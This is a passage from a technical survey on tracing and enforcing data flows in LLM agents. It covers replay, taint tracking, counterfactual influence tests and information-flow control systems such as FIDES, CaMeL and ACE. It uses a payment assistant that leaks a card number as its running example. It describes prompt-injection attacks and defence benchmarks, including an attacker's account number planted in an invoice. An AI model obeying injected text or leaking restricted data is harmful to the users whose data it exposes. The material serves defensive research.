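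SymTrace compares each request from the restarted program with the recorded one and stops at the first mismatch. This works only if the agent's own code always reacts the same way to the same responses, and if the record includes every outside input that affected the run. Replayed tool calls have no effects outside the program. Replaying run 4 would return the recorded message that the note was saved, without saving a note. An investigator can replay a call to an email tool without sending the email again, but if the agent then continues live, it may look for a note that doesn't exist.

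Other systems from 2026 work on the same principle. The system in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) uses a proxy, a program between the agent and the network, to record all of the agent's external traffic, then replays it with the network cut off. All 250 test replays were faithful to the record. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) stores each model response under a hash of the whole request that produced it. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the log. In permissive mode, a request with no match goes to the live model, so part of the replay may be new. *PACE* (2026) calls a repeat with live model calls a "non-deterministic replication" rather than a replay.

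*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mixture of the two, in which the experimenter runs a new model or prompt with the recorded tool results. This holds the outside world fixed while the model or prompt changes. Khatchadourian points out that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for calls that the new run makes but the record doesn't contain.

A perfect replay score is evidence that the recorder works, not that the agent is predictable. It doesn't measure how often the assistant would leak the card number. *Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that it also doesn't show that the outside world still resembles the one in the record. Replay doesn't explain how data flowed through the run either. Replaying run 2, for example, would produce the same email, including the card number, without showing which text in the context the number came from.

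Developers can make that question easier by restricting what each step receives. In the method that Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, call execution lineage, every step declares its inputs in advance and receives nothing else. Each step *v* has an identifier

*k*(*v*) = *h*(specification of *v*, inputs of *v*, identifiers of the steps it depends on)

where *h* is a hash function. If the identifier hasn't changed, the program reuses the stored result. If it has, the program recomputes that step and everything that depends on it. Suppose ordinary code extracted the date and amount from the payment record, and a model then wrote the email from those two values alone. The lineage would show that the card number never reached the model. The price is that the developer, not the model, decides which steps exist, so the method doesn't suit an agent that has to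 choose its own tools.

### Matching a tool call to its source

NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues present in *Ghost in the Agent*, infers links from the trace of an agent that had a free choice of tools. It builds a graph in which each node is a tool call, with its arguments, its labels and the session it belongs to. The edges carry labels from one call to the next, along with the kind of evidence for the link and a confidence score. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint uses the graph to collect the labelled sources that could have reached it. It then looks for explicit flows with four checks, starting with the cheapest:

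1. **Planted marker.** During the run, NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to the result of a source. If the string turns up in a sink's arguments, the source's text almost certainly did too.
2. **Shared text.** NeuroTaint finds the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 is enough for a link.
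3. **Similar meaning.** A small language model turns each text into a vector, and NeuroTaint measures the angle between the two. The cosine of the angle must be at least 0.60.
4. **Matching by fragment.** NeuroTaint splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the arguments, so that one relevant paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

A marker planted in the record is the most reliable check, but it works only if the model copies it. An email that contained only the card number from the record would not include the marker. An investigator can't add a marker to a trace that already exists. The marker also becomes part of the model's context, so it could change what the agent does.

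To see the second check at work, suppose the payment record reads "Date 3 March, amount 9,400, card 5500 1111 2222 3333, code 481". In run 1 the email says "The payment on 3 March was 9,400". In run 2 it adds "card 5500 1111 2222 3333, code 481". Counting whole words for simplicity, the scores are:

| Source text | Run 1 email | Run 2 email |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record (12 words) | 3/7 = 0.43 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
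| Card number alone (4 words) | 0/4 = 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

With the whole record as one source, both emails pass the threshold easily. NeuroTaint would correctly report a flow from the record to the auditor in both runs, but this wouldn't distinguish the proper email from the leak, because its labels identify the tool call that returned the data, not the field. To tell the runs apart, someone would have to label each field as a separate source, as in the second row. But short fields can match by accident. If matches are counted in characters, three digits in the right order would link an email to a 16-digit card number, since 3/16 is about 0.19.

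If the model spelled out the card number in words, the second row's score for run 2 would fall to zero. The link would then depend on the third check, and nobody can tell in advance whether the digits and the words would produce similar enough vectors. If the record were one entry in a year's bank statement, the comparison with the whole statement might fail as well, leaving only the fragment check.

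### Flows that leave no text behind

When all four checks fail, NeuroTaint looks for an implicit flow. Suppose the assistant read the record and then posted only "Please look at today's payments" to the chat channel. NeuroTaint gives a judge model the agent's history and a second version in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the record. The judge predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If it predicts that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow, with the judge's own confidence.

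The judge predicts what the agent would have done with the neutral text, without the agent being run again. A yes or no also can't describe a random agent that would post the message in 60% of runs with the record and 40% without it. Replacing the whole record may not show which part of it mattered. An assistant that found no payment would have little reason to mention payments, so the judge would probably answer no whether or not the size of the amount had mattered.

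In the original run 3, the message contains the date and the amount. The shared-text check succeeds, so NeuroTaint never sends the question to the judge, and it remains unknown whether the amount led the assistant to choose the chat channel.

NeuroTaint can also miss influence because it replaces sources one at a time. If the assistant had read two unusually large payments and either would have prompted the message, replacing only one would change nothing. The judge could correctly answer both times that the message would still have been sent, and NeuroTaint would report no influence from either payment.

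### Following a note into a later session

In the later session of run 4, the assistant posts a card number from its old note, and the trace of that session alone doesn't show that the number came from a payment record.

NeuroTaint handles this by storing the labels alongside the note and saving its graph at the end of the session. When the agent retrieves the note, NeuroTaint restores the labels, so the note again counts as data from `read_file`. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm. When the agent posts the card number, the shared-text check matches it to the note, and NeuroTaint can report the whole path from the record through the note to the channel.

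This requires NeuroTaint to observe every write and every retrieval. It monitors tool calls, but in the running example the surrounding program adds old notes to the context without a tool call, so the developer would have to report that step separately. Rewording is also more likely to cause a missed match when text is retrieved from memory, because the similarity threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.85, presumably to avoid false matches. A note that the agent summarised and later paraphrased could fall below that threshold.

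Most memory software doesn't keep such a history. According to Wang and colleagues, systems such as MemGPT and Mem0 are designed mainly for good recall, personalisation and efficiency, and give limited support for tracing where a memory came from or what it later affected.

### Results on 400 scenarios

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled flows from sources to sinks in agents, so they built one, TaintBench. It has 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the 400 scenarios, data should flow from the source to the sink. In the rest, both may appear, but no data should pass between them. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model.

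The comparison was with a baseline modelled on FIDES, which treats the existence of a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. F1 combines precision and recall into one score (their harmonic mean). The last column, added here for comparison, gives the scores of a detector that flags every scenario:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
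| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.667 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. It found 28 of the 30 flows that crossed sessions or agents, where the baseline found 5, and 37 of the 40 implicit flows, where the baseline found 17.

The baseline is weak, since flagging everything would have scored higher. The real FIDES is designed to prevent forbidden flows while an agent runs, so it makes sense for it to treat possible flows as real. An investigator needs to know which flows actually happened. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a failure to connect it properly than a limit of the method. Excluding those four raises its F1 only to 0.58, so they don't explain the gap.

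NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 clean scenarios in which the outgoing text was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it. It wrongly flagged only two of the other 186. Its precision therefore depends on how common these lookalikes are. If lookalikes had made up half of the clean scenarios, with the same error rates, precision would have been about 0.65. They would be common in the payment assistant's work, for example whenever the user's request already mentions the amount.

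A second review can remove some of these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 examined the 203 flagged scenarios and cleared all 16 false alarms, but it also cleared 8 of the 187 real flows. Its task, however, was to decide whether an action was unsafe, not where the data came from.

The choice of thresholds may also have improved NeuroTaint's results. Cai and colleagues mention a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies applied only to clean scenarios, the thresholds were set using part of the answer NeuroTaint was supposed to find. An investigator with an unlabelled trace wouldn't know which threshold to use.

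The most serious problem is that the labels were assigned to scenarios, and a non-deterministic agent may not do what its scenario specifies. Two of the researchers checked all 400 scenario templates, but only representative traces. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. The researchers suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before any data reached a sink. If so, many of the apparent misses were runs with no flow to detect. Some of the 13 misses in the main test could also be runs of this kind, and an agent could have copied source text in a scenario labelled clean.

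The scoring also hides differences between runs. The team ran each scenario five times and counted a flow as detected only if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs. If the payment assistant sent the card number to the auditor in only two runs, and NeuroTaint flagged it both times, the benchmark would record a miss.

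## Testing whether data influenced a tool choice

The trace of run 3 doesn't show whether an unusually large amount led the payment assistant to post to the chat channel. An investigator who can still run the agent can test this by removing the amount, running the agent again and comparing the runs, whereas NeuroTaint asks a model to predict the influence.

### Why one comparison is not enough

For a repeatable agent, data influenced a tool call when removing the data and keeping everything else the same changes the call or makes it disappear. Running the agent once with the data and once without it is enough to test this for that request and that record.

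With a random agent, two runs can differ when nobody has removed anything, and they can agree although the data mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant calls `post_message` in 70% of runs when the amount is unusually large and in 40% when an ordinary amount replaces it. The table compares this with an assistant that posts half the time whatever the amount:

| Result of one pair of runs | Amount matters (70% and 40%) | Amount makes no difference (50% and 50%) |
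|---|---|---|
| Posts only with the large amount | 42% | 25% |
| Posts only with the ordinary amount | 12% | 25% |
| Posts both times | 28% | 25% |
| Posts neither time | 18% | 25% |

The result in the first row, which looks like proof of influence, appears in only 42% of pairs when the amount affects the tool choice. It also appears by chance in 25% of pairs when the amount has no effect.

### Influence as a difference of probabilities

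A definition that works for random agents compares probabilities instead of single runs:

influence = *P*(call | data present) − *P*(call | data removed)

In the example, the influence is 30 percentage points. To detect it, an investigator runs the agent *n* times on each side and compares how often it makes the call. If the true probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₀, the usual approximation for the number of runs is

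*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no influence, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an influence of the stated size. For 70% and 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 runs on each side. Smaller influences cost far more:

| Chance of the call, without and with the data | Runs needed on each side |
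|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 40 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Forty runs are enough to detect the first influence but not to measure it precisely. If the assistant posted in 28 of 40 runs with the large amount and 16 of 40 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the influence would be 9 to 51 percentage points.

Subtracting the two probabilities also makes rare calls look unimportant. Data that raises the chance of a leak from 0.1% to 1% has an influence of 0.9 percentage points, although it makes the leak ten times as likely. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines influence as log *p*₁ − log *p*₀, which gives 2.3 for this case and 0.56 for the 70% and 40% example.

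The same idea applies to the text of a tool argument. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes sampling responses to the original and the changed input, turning them into vectors and measuring how much the two groups differ. A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the groups many times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

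### Several sources and sinks

With *k* sources, the investigator needs one set of *n* runs with everything present and another set for each removed source, or (*k* + 1)*n* runs in total. Extra sinks add comparisons but no runs, because each run records every tool the agent called. The payment record's four fields and three sinks make 12 comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46% if the comparisons were independent. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps that overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of runs per set from 40 to 69, and the total from 200 to 345.

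Removing one source at a time can also mislead when sources act together. Suppose the assistant reads a payment record and an old note about large payments. These are two invented ways in which they could affect its chance of posting:

| What the context contains | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Record only | 0% | 60% |
| Note only | 0% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

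If both are needed, removing either one stops the post, so each appears responsible for the full 60 points. If either is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a source's effect over every order in which someone could add the sources. For the record, writing *v* for the chance of posting, it is

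½[*v*(record) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(note)]

This gives the record and the note 30 points each in both columns. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested the method on a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong. The two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the total across all steps was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91.

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, so they don't show whether removing the note alone would prevent the post. The investigator can find out by comparing runs with both sources to runs with only the record. Fully describing how *k* sources combine requires testing all 2^*k* combinations. To learn only whether any of the restricted data mattered, the investigator can remove all of it at once and compare runs with and without it.

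### What to put in place of the data

An agent that finds a gap where it expected a payment record may retry, apologise or stop. Its behaviour then changes because something is missing, whatever the record contained. The replacement therefore determines what the test measures:

| Replacement for the payment record | What a change in the tool choice suggests |
|---|---|
| An error message | The agent needed a record |
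| The same record with an ordinary amount | The size of the amount mattered |
| The same facts, with commands reworded as descriptions | Instructions hidden in the record mattered |
| The same record with its fields in another order | The agent is sensitive to layout |

The last row is a control. If reordering the fields changes the chance of a post by 20 percentage points, a 30-point change from a different amount is much weaker evidence that the amount influenced the choice.

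The third row shows how AttriGuard looks for prompt injection. AttriGuard uses a model to turn structured data into sentences, commands into reports and claimed reasons into neutral statements. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. This is the wrong test for a privacy leak. The amount stays in both versions, so the test would miss its influence on the choice.

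*MELON* (2025) keeps the tool results and replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the agent still makes a similar call, the request probably wasn't the cause.

### Which part of the run to repeat

After changing the data, an investigator can let the agent continue freely, which captures effects that pass through later steps. But the agent also resamples each of those steps. Shah's tool reruns the agent from each step in turn, without changing any data, to find where a failure began. Restarting at an irrelevant early step can prevent the failure because the agent also resamples the decisive step. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling changes the outcome.

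A test can use less computation by keeping the earlier steps fixed and sampling only the next decision. ContextEvo, a system described in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), does this by editing the context at one decision and comparing several samples from each version. Forty samples then take 40 model calls instead of 40 whole runs, and no tool has to run.

Keeping earlier steps fixed can hide influence, though. If the assistant has already written "this payment is unusually large", changing the amount in the record leaves that sentence in place, where it can still affect the tool choice. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from a defence against prompt injection. When the system cleaned the malicious text but left the agent's earlier reasoning, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time, compared with 0.29% when it also hid the reasoning.

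### Cheaper tests

AttriGuard re-runs each step only once. It lets a call go ahead if the second run contains the same call, or one that a judge model classifies as consistent with the user's task. A single pair of runs works much better here than in the 70% and 40% example because a successful injection usually has a large effect. If an attack raised the chance of a call from 2% to 95%, one pair would reveal it 93% of the time.

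He et al. tested AttriGuard with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. None of the standard attacks succeeded, but the agents completed about 3% fewer harmless tasks and token use roughly doubled. With Gemini 2.5, attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences.

Where token probabilities are available, an investigator can compare them without sampling. CausalArmor calculates

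Δ = log *P*(call | full context) − log *P*(call | context without the source)

and divides by the number of tokens in the call. It does this for the user's request and for each tool result, and intervenes if a tool result has more influence than the request. In an online shopping test with Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the attack success rate from 89% to 4%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 74% to 71%.

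Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, so CausalArmor takes them from a smaller open model. This was good enough to stop most attacks, but it measures influence on the smaller model rather than on the agent's model. The calculation also covers only one exact string. If the agent reasons before it acts, many different reasoning texts could lead to the same call, and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

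Asking a model to judge the influence takes even less compute, but it is unreliable. Shah reports that on a benchmark called Who&When, the best model judges identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. He and his colleagues warn against asking the agent itself, because an agent under attack can invent a justification.

### Using the same random numbers in both runs

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to give both sides the same luck. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, choose each token by the rule

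token = the *t* with the largest value of log *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t* and *u*ₜ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Over many draws, each token comes up with exactly the probability the model gave it. If both runs use the same *u*, unchanged probabilities produce the same token, so chance alone cannot cause a difference as long as the arithmetic is repeatable.

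Suppose the assistant chooses between two tool names in a single random draw, with the same 70% and 40% probabilities as before. In each pair, there is then a 30% chance that the assistant posts only with the large amount, and the opposite never happens. Five pairs have an 83% chance of revealing the influence, whereas the test with independent runs needed 40 on each side.

This advantage shrinks when the agent writes text before choosing. One extra word in its plan moves the tool name to a later position, where the sampler uses a different random number. According to *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026), the same thing happens in epidemic simulations when one extra infection shifts the random numbers used for every later event. Shah considers it hard to share random numbers once two contexts diverge, and leaves the problem for later work. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025)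 notes that pairing helps only when outcomes with the same seed are positively correlated.

A difference between paired runs also doesn't show that the data mattered for a sensible reason. Chatzi and colleagues had a Llama model write a story about a captain named Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reran the model with the same random numbers. Both stories began the same way, but Lyra ended up alone, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love.

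Whether this method attributes one particular post to the amount depends on the sampling rule. Under the Gumbel rule, 43% of the posts made with the large amount (30 out of 70) would not have happened with the ordinary one. Another rule could produce the same posting probabilities, 70% and 40%, while making that share as high as 86%. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the probabilities alone can't determine which rule is right.

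If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer values that fit the observed text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) warns that such token-level methods always make the observed token more likely in the alternative run. This can mislead if, for example, the agent picks tools by number and the new context lists them in a different order.

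### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use influence to avoid giving every output the strictest label in its context. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an output from the full context.
2. The system calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same output using only the documents allowed under a less strict label.
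3. If the output remains almost as likely, the system accepts the less strict label.
4. The system discards the first output, and the model writes a new one from the allowed documents alone.

"Almost as likely" means that perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, rises by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ. The system searches through labels instead of every combination of documents, so with two labels, it needs only one extra comparison, however many documents there are.

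In the payment example, the assistant would first draft an email from the whole record. If that draft would have been almost as likely given only the date and amount, the assistant would write the email again without seeing the card number. The new email can't contain the card number, even if the influence estimate was wrong.

The first test used Llama 2 models from 2023. Each question came with 14 documents, which can be combined in about 16,000 ways, and the method had to find every set that contained the answer with no unnecessary documents. In one example, either documents A, B and C or documents A and D were enough. The method found exactly the right sets for 86% of questions. Asking the model which documents had influenced it worked for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

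A second test used 40 hand-written agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a less strict label. The method found that label in 17 of the 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, compared with 9 and 16 when the model was simply asked. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17 out of 20 could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

News articles were harder, and the smaller model correctly relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it dropped one that the answer needed. Such mistakes can make the rewritten answer worse, but they don't put restricted text into it.

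One implicit flow remains because the system looks at the restricted data when it decides whether to relax the label. If a relaxed email goes out and a restricted one doesn't, the auditor could learn something from whether an email arrives.

### When an estimate can relax a label

Siddiqui and colleagues' method can use an imperfect estimate because it generates the final output from a context without the restricted data. If a system keeps the original output instead, an error in the estimate can leak that data.

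Sampling is poor evidence for removing a label in that case. Suppose the assistant posts in 20 of 40 runs with the large amount and in 20 of 40 runs without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 22 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to one point would take about 19,200 runs of each kind. The result would apply only to the tested context and replacement, even if the agent were repeatable and there were no sampling error. An attacker could also write text that has no effect in the tested context but a large effect in others.

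*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels that record how much information an output carries about its sources. A rule could then permit outputs that carry less than a set amount. Guaranteeing that limit would require an upper bound on the information, which a sampled estimate doesn't provide.

Estimates are more useful for deciding where to investigate. If the large amount made the payment assistant more likely to post to the chat channel, an investigator would have good reason to check what it did with other large payments. Estimates don't show whether an influence was improper, because data is sometimes supposed to affect the choice. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise.

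## Enforcing data-flow rules whatever the model chooses

A developer can prevent the payment assistant from emailing a card number to the auditor even without knowing how often it would try. The developer applies the safe rule from the static map, giving each output the combined label of the whole context instead of estimating each input's influence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes tracking labels through a model as an open problem, so this remains the safe assumption. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against a rule before the tool runs.

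### Checking calls instead of predicting them

At the start of a run, the payment assistant's context holds only instructions and the user's request, which anyone may read. Once `read_file` returns the record, the context also contains the card number, so its combined label is {user}. Everything the model writes from then on has that label too. An email to the auditor fails the check because the auditor is not in {user}, and a post to the chat channel fails for the same reason.

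The check doesn't depend on the email's wording, so it works whether the model copies the card number, translates it or spells it out. The number never reaches the auditor by email, whether the model would otherwise leak it in 1% of runs or 99%.

But it also blocks the email the user asked for, unless the program labels each field separately and keeps the record out of the context. The table compares the two approaches on the calls from the four example runs:

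| Call the model might make | One label for the whole context | A label for each field |
|---|---|---|
| Date and amount to the auditor | Blocked | Allowed |
| Whole record to the auditor | Blocked | Blocked |
| Date and amount to the chat channel | Blocked | Blocked |
| Whole record into a note | Allowed, and the note keeps its label | Allowed, and each field keeps its label |
| Card number from the note to the chat channel | Blocked | Blocked |

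With field labels, the check is correct for every call. The result in the last row depends on the program restoring the labels when it loads the note in a later session.

### How FIDES works

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, puts trust and permitted readers into one label. Readers combine as in the first section, and combined data is trusted only if every part is. Writing ⊔ for combining labels,

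(trusted, {user, auditor}) ⊔ (untrusted, {user}) = (untrusted, {user})

The basic agent loop then becomes:

1. The program labels the instructions and the user's request, normally as trusted and public.
2. It sends the context to the model and gives the reply the combined label of the whole context.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the program checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the rule for that tool. A call that fails does not run.
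4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and any stored data that the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.
5. The program adds the result to the context and updates the context's label.

There are two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a tool call with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data could have influenced it. The permitted-flow rule allows a tool call that sends data out only if every recipient has permission to read that data.

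*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026), a follow-up to FIDES, explains that a call that sends data out needs to pass only one of these rules. It treats the decision to send data as intentional if no untrusted text could have influenced it. That is reasonable when the threat is an attacker, but it doesn't protect against a model's chance mistakes. In run 2 of the payment example, the request and the company's own record are both trusted, so requiring only one rule would let the card number go to the auditor. To prevent accidental leaks, a developer has to enforce the permitted-flow rule even when the other rule is satisfied.

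FIDES keeps the context's label from tightening by hiding data in variables. When a tool returns a field with a stricter label than the context, the program stores the field and shows the model only a name for it. The model can use that name in later calls, and the program fills in the value. The payment task could then go like this:

```
read_file()                                   -> #date, #amount, #card, #code
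query_llm("State the date and amount",
          #date, #amount)                     -> #message
send_email("auditor@example.com", #message)
```

Here `query_llm` calls a second, isolated model that has no tools. Its output gets the combined label of the context and the variables it received. That label is {user, auditor}, so the email passes. If the main model had also included `#card`, the label would have been {user} and the program would have blocked the email.

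In some tasks, the main model's next step depends on what the data contains. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model can load the emails into its own context, but that context then becomes untrusted. Alternatively, it can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question and load only the answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it.

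FIDES records the type of each answer in that answer's label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted text. A yes or no is too short to contain an attacker's instructions, but an attacker who wrote one of the emails could still make the answer wrong.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without rule checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

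The checks also stopped many harmless tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Across all 97 tasks, this works out at about 82% for the unprotected agent, 41% for the basic agent with checks and 52% for FIDES. A better model used the variables more effectively. With the four settings weighted equally, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used o1, an early reasoning model.

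The perfect security score depends partly on how the team assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company labelling its own data has no list of attacks to work from. The tested version also left out the yes-or-no answers, and it hid data because it was untrusted but never because it was confidential. The results therefore give little evidence of how well FIDES would handle the payment task.

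### Does the argument need a deterministic model?

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can guarantee a property called explicit secrecy. This property requires all the public data to come out the same when the tool calls from one run are applied to two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets.

This property doesn't cover implicit flows. For example, if the assistant opens a public exchange-rate page only when a payment is large, anyone who can see the visit learns something about the amount. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such flows would be too restrictive, because the agent could hardly do anything in public after reading a secret.

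The proof assumes that the model is a deterministic function, but most of the argument works without that assumption. The check uses labels rather than probabilities, so if the labels are correct before a step, they are correct after it, whichever reply the model samples. Explicit secrecy also concerns one run at a time, and once a run's random numbers are fixed, the model is a deterministic function of its context. The proof therefore covers every run, as long as the random numbers don't depend on the secrets.

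*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as untrusted and proves that its output can't forge an approval or widen what an approval covers.

The account of which tasks an agent can complete doesn't carry over to random models. Costa and colleagues say that a planner can do a task if it succeeds for every possible state of the stored data, but a random model has a success rate for each state instead. An implicit flow can also show up as a difference in frequency, like the 70% and 40% in the previous section, so someone who watched many runs could learn about the amounts. The next section discusses proofs that account for such frequencies.

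### Writing the plan before reading the data

Another approach is to have the model write the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this. One model turns the user's request into a program and never sees what the tools return. An isolated model extracts values from the untrusted text. CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these tags against a rule for each tool.

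For the payment task, the plan could be the five-line program from the first section, so an analyst again has code to examine. The model might write a different program on the next run, but each one is complete and readable before any tool runs. A checker can reject a program that puts the whole record in the email.

ACE, the system that Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, also keeps the descriptions of installed tools away from the planner, since a malicious description could influence the plan. It works in three phases:

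1. A model reads only the user's request, invents the tools it would need, such as "document loader", and writes a program that uses them.
2. ACE matches each invented tool to an installed one and checks the flows in the resulting program.
3. It runs the program, with each tool in its own container.

ACE's checker also covers implicit flows within the plan. It adds the label of an if-statement's condition to everything inside the branches, so it would catch Denning and Denning's two-line program, which reveals x without copying it. It repeats the analysis of a loop until the labels stop changing, because some leaks appear only on a later pass. For example, a loop might send a variable's contents to the network and then load bank details into that variable. The first pass would be harmless, but the second would leak the details. Li and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the check because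 their planning language is based on Python, whose behaviour is too complex for them to analyse fully.

In 1,054 test cases from the attack benchmark InjecAgent, ACE never ran an attacker's tool. It used the correct tool in 84% of cases with GPT-4o and about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. These tests didn't check whether the final answer was right. On a separate benchmark that did, ACE got 80 to 100% of tasks right with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL, whose tracking has leaks that the next section describes, completes up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a drop similar to that of FIDES.

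An agent that follows a fixed plan can still act on bad data. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in which an attacker has inserted their own account number. The agent follows the right steps and pays the attacker. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, therefore combines a fixed plan with label checks on every argument. But paying a genuine invoice also requires data to flow from an outside document to a payment, so a rule that blocks this flow would block genuine payments too.

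In their tests on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, an agent with only a fixed plan completed 53% of harmless tasks, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the label checks stopped those four attacks but reduced the completion rate to 29%, mostly because the checks rejected plans that passed outside data to a sensitive tool. Planning without tool descriptions, as ACE does, reduced the completion rate to 14% even without label checks, because SPA usually failed to match the invented tools to real ones.

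Some tasks can't be planned in advance. A plan can include a branch for a case the model foresees, such as a payment above 10,000. But if a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", no model can write the steps before the list has been read. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks, including 44% of the banking tasks, as ones where the right tool calls or final answer depend on what the agent reads.

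*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) still checks the whole program but lets the agent plan as it goes. The model writes a program in Haskell, a language whose type system restricts which actions a program may take and which values it may pass to them. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks these rules. For the payment task, a developer could make `send_email` accept only a special type of text, which a program could build only from the date and the amount.

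A program can also call the model again with the results so far, and the new program the model writes must follow the same rules or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues report that this approach completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. When the type checker rejects a program, the model gets the error message and tries again, so a rejected first attempt adds time but doesn't leak data.

### How randomness becomes a cost

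With these rules in place, if the model chooses a tool call that would cause a forbidden flow, the call is blocked. The model's choices can still vary between runs, so the agent may finish its task in some runs but not in others.

Each new piece of data can tighten the context's label but never loosen it, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in random order and one returns restricted data. The restricted part of the run, from that call onward, averages about half the calls. If four calls return restricted data, the restricted part starts at the first of them and averages 84%.

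In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents without running a model. They generated thousands of tasks, tried many valid orders of tool calls for each, and counted the calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries. Using more agents also helped, as did assigning sensitive tools to particular agents, but more agents meant more connections to monitor. Labels spread even with an ideal network for each task.

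The same request can pass on one run and fail on another because of one unnecessary step. In one Slack task, Costa and colleagues found that FIDES listed all the channels even though the user had named the right one. The list contained untrusted data, which lowered the trust level of the context.

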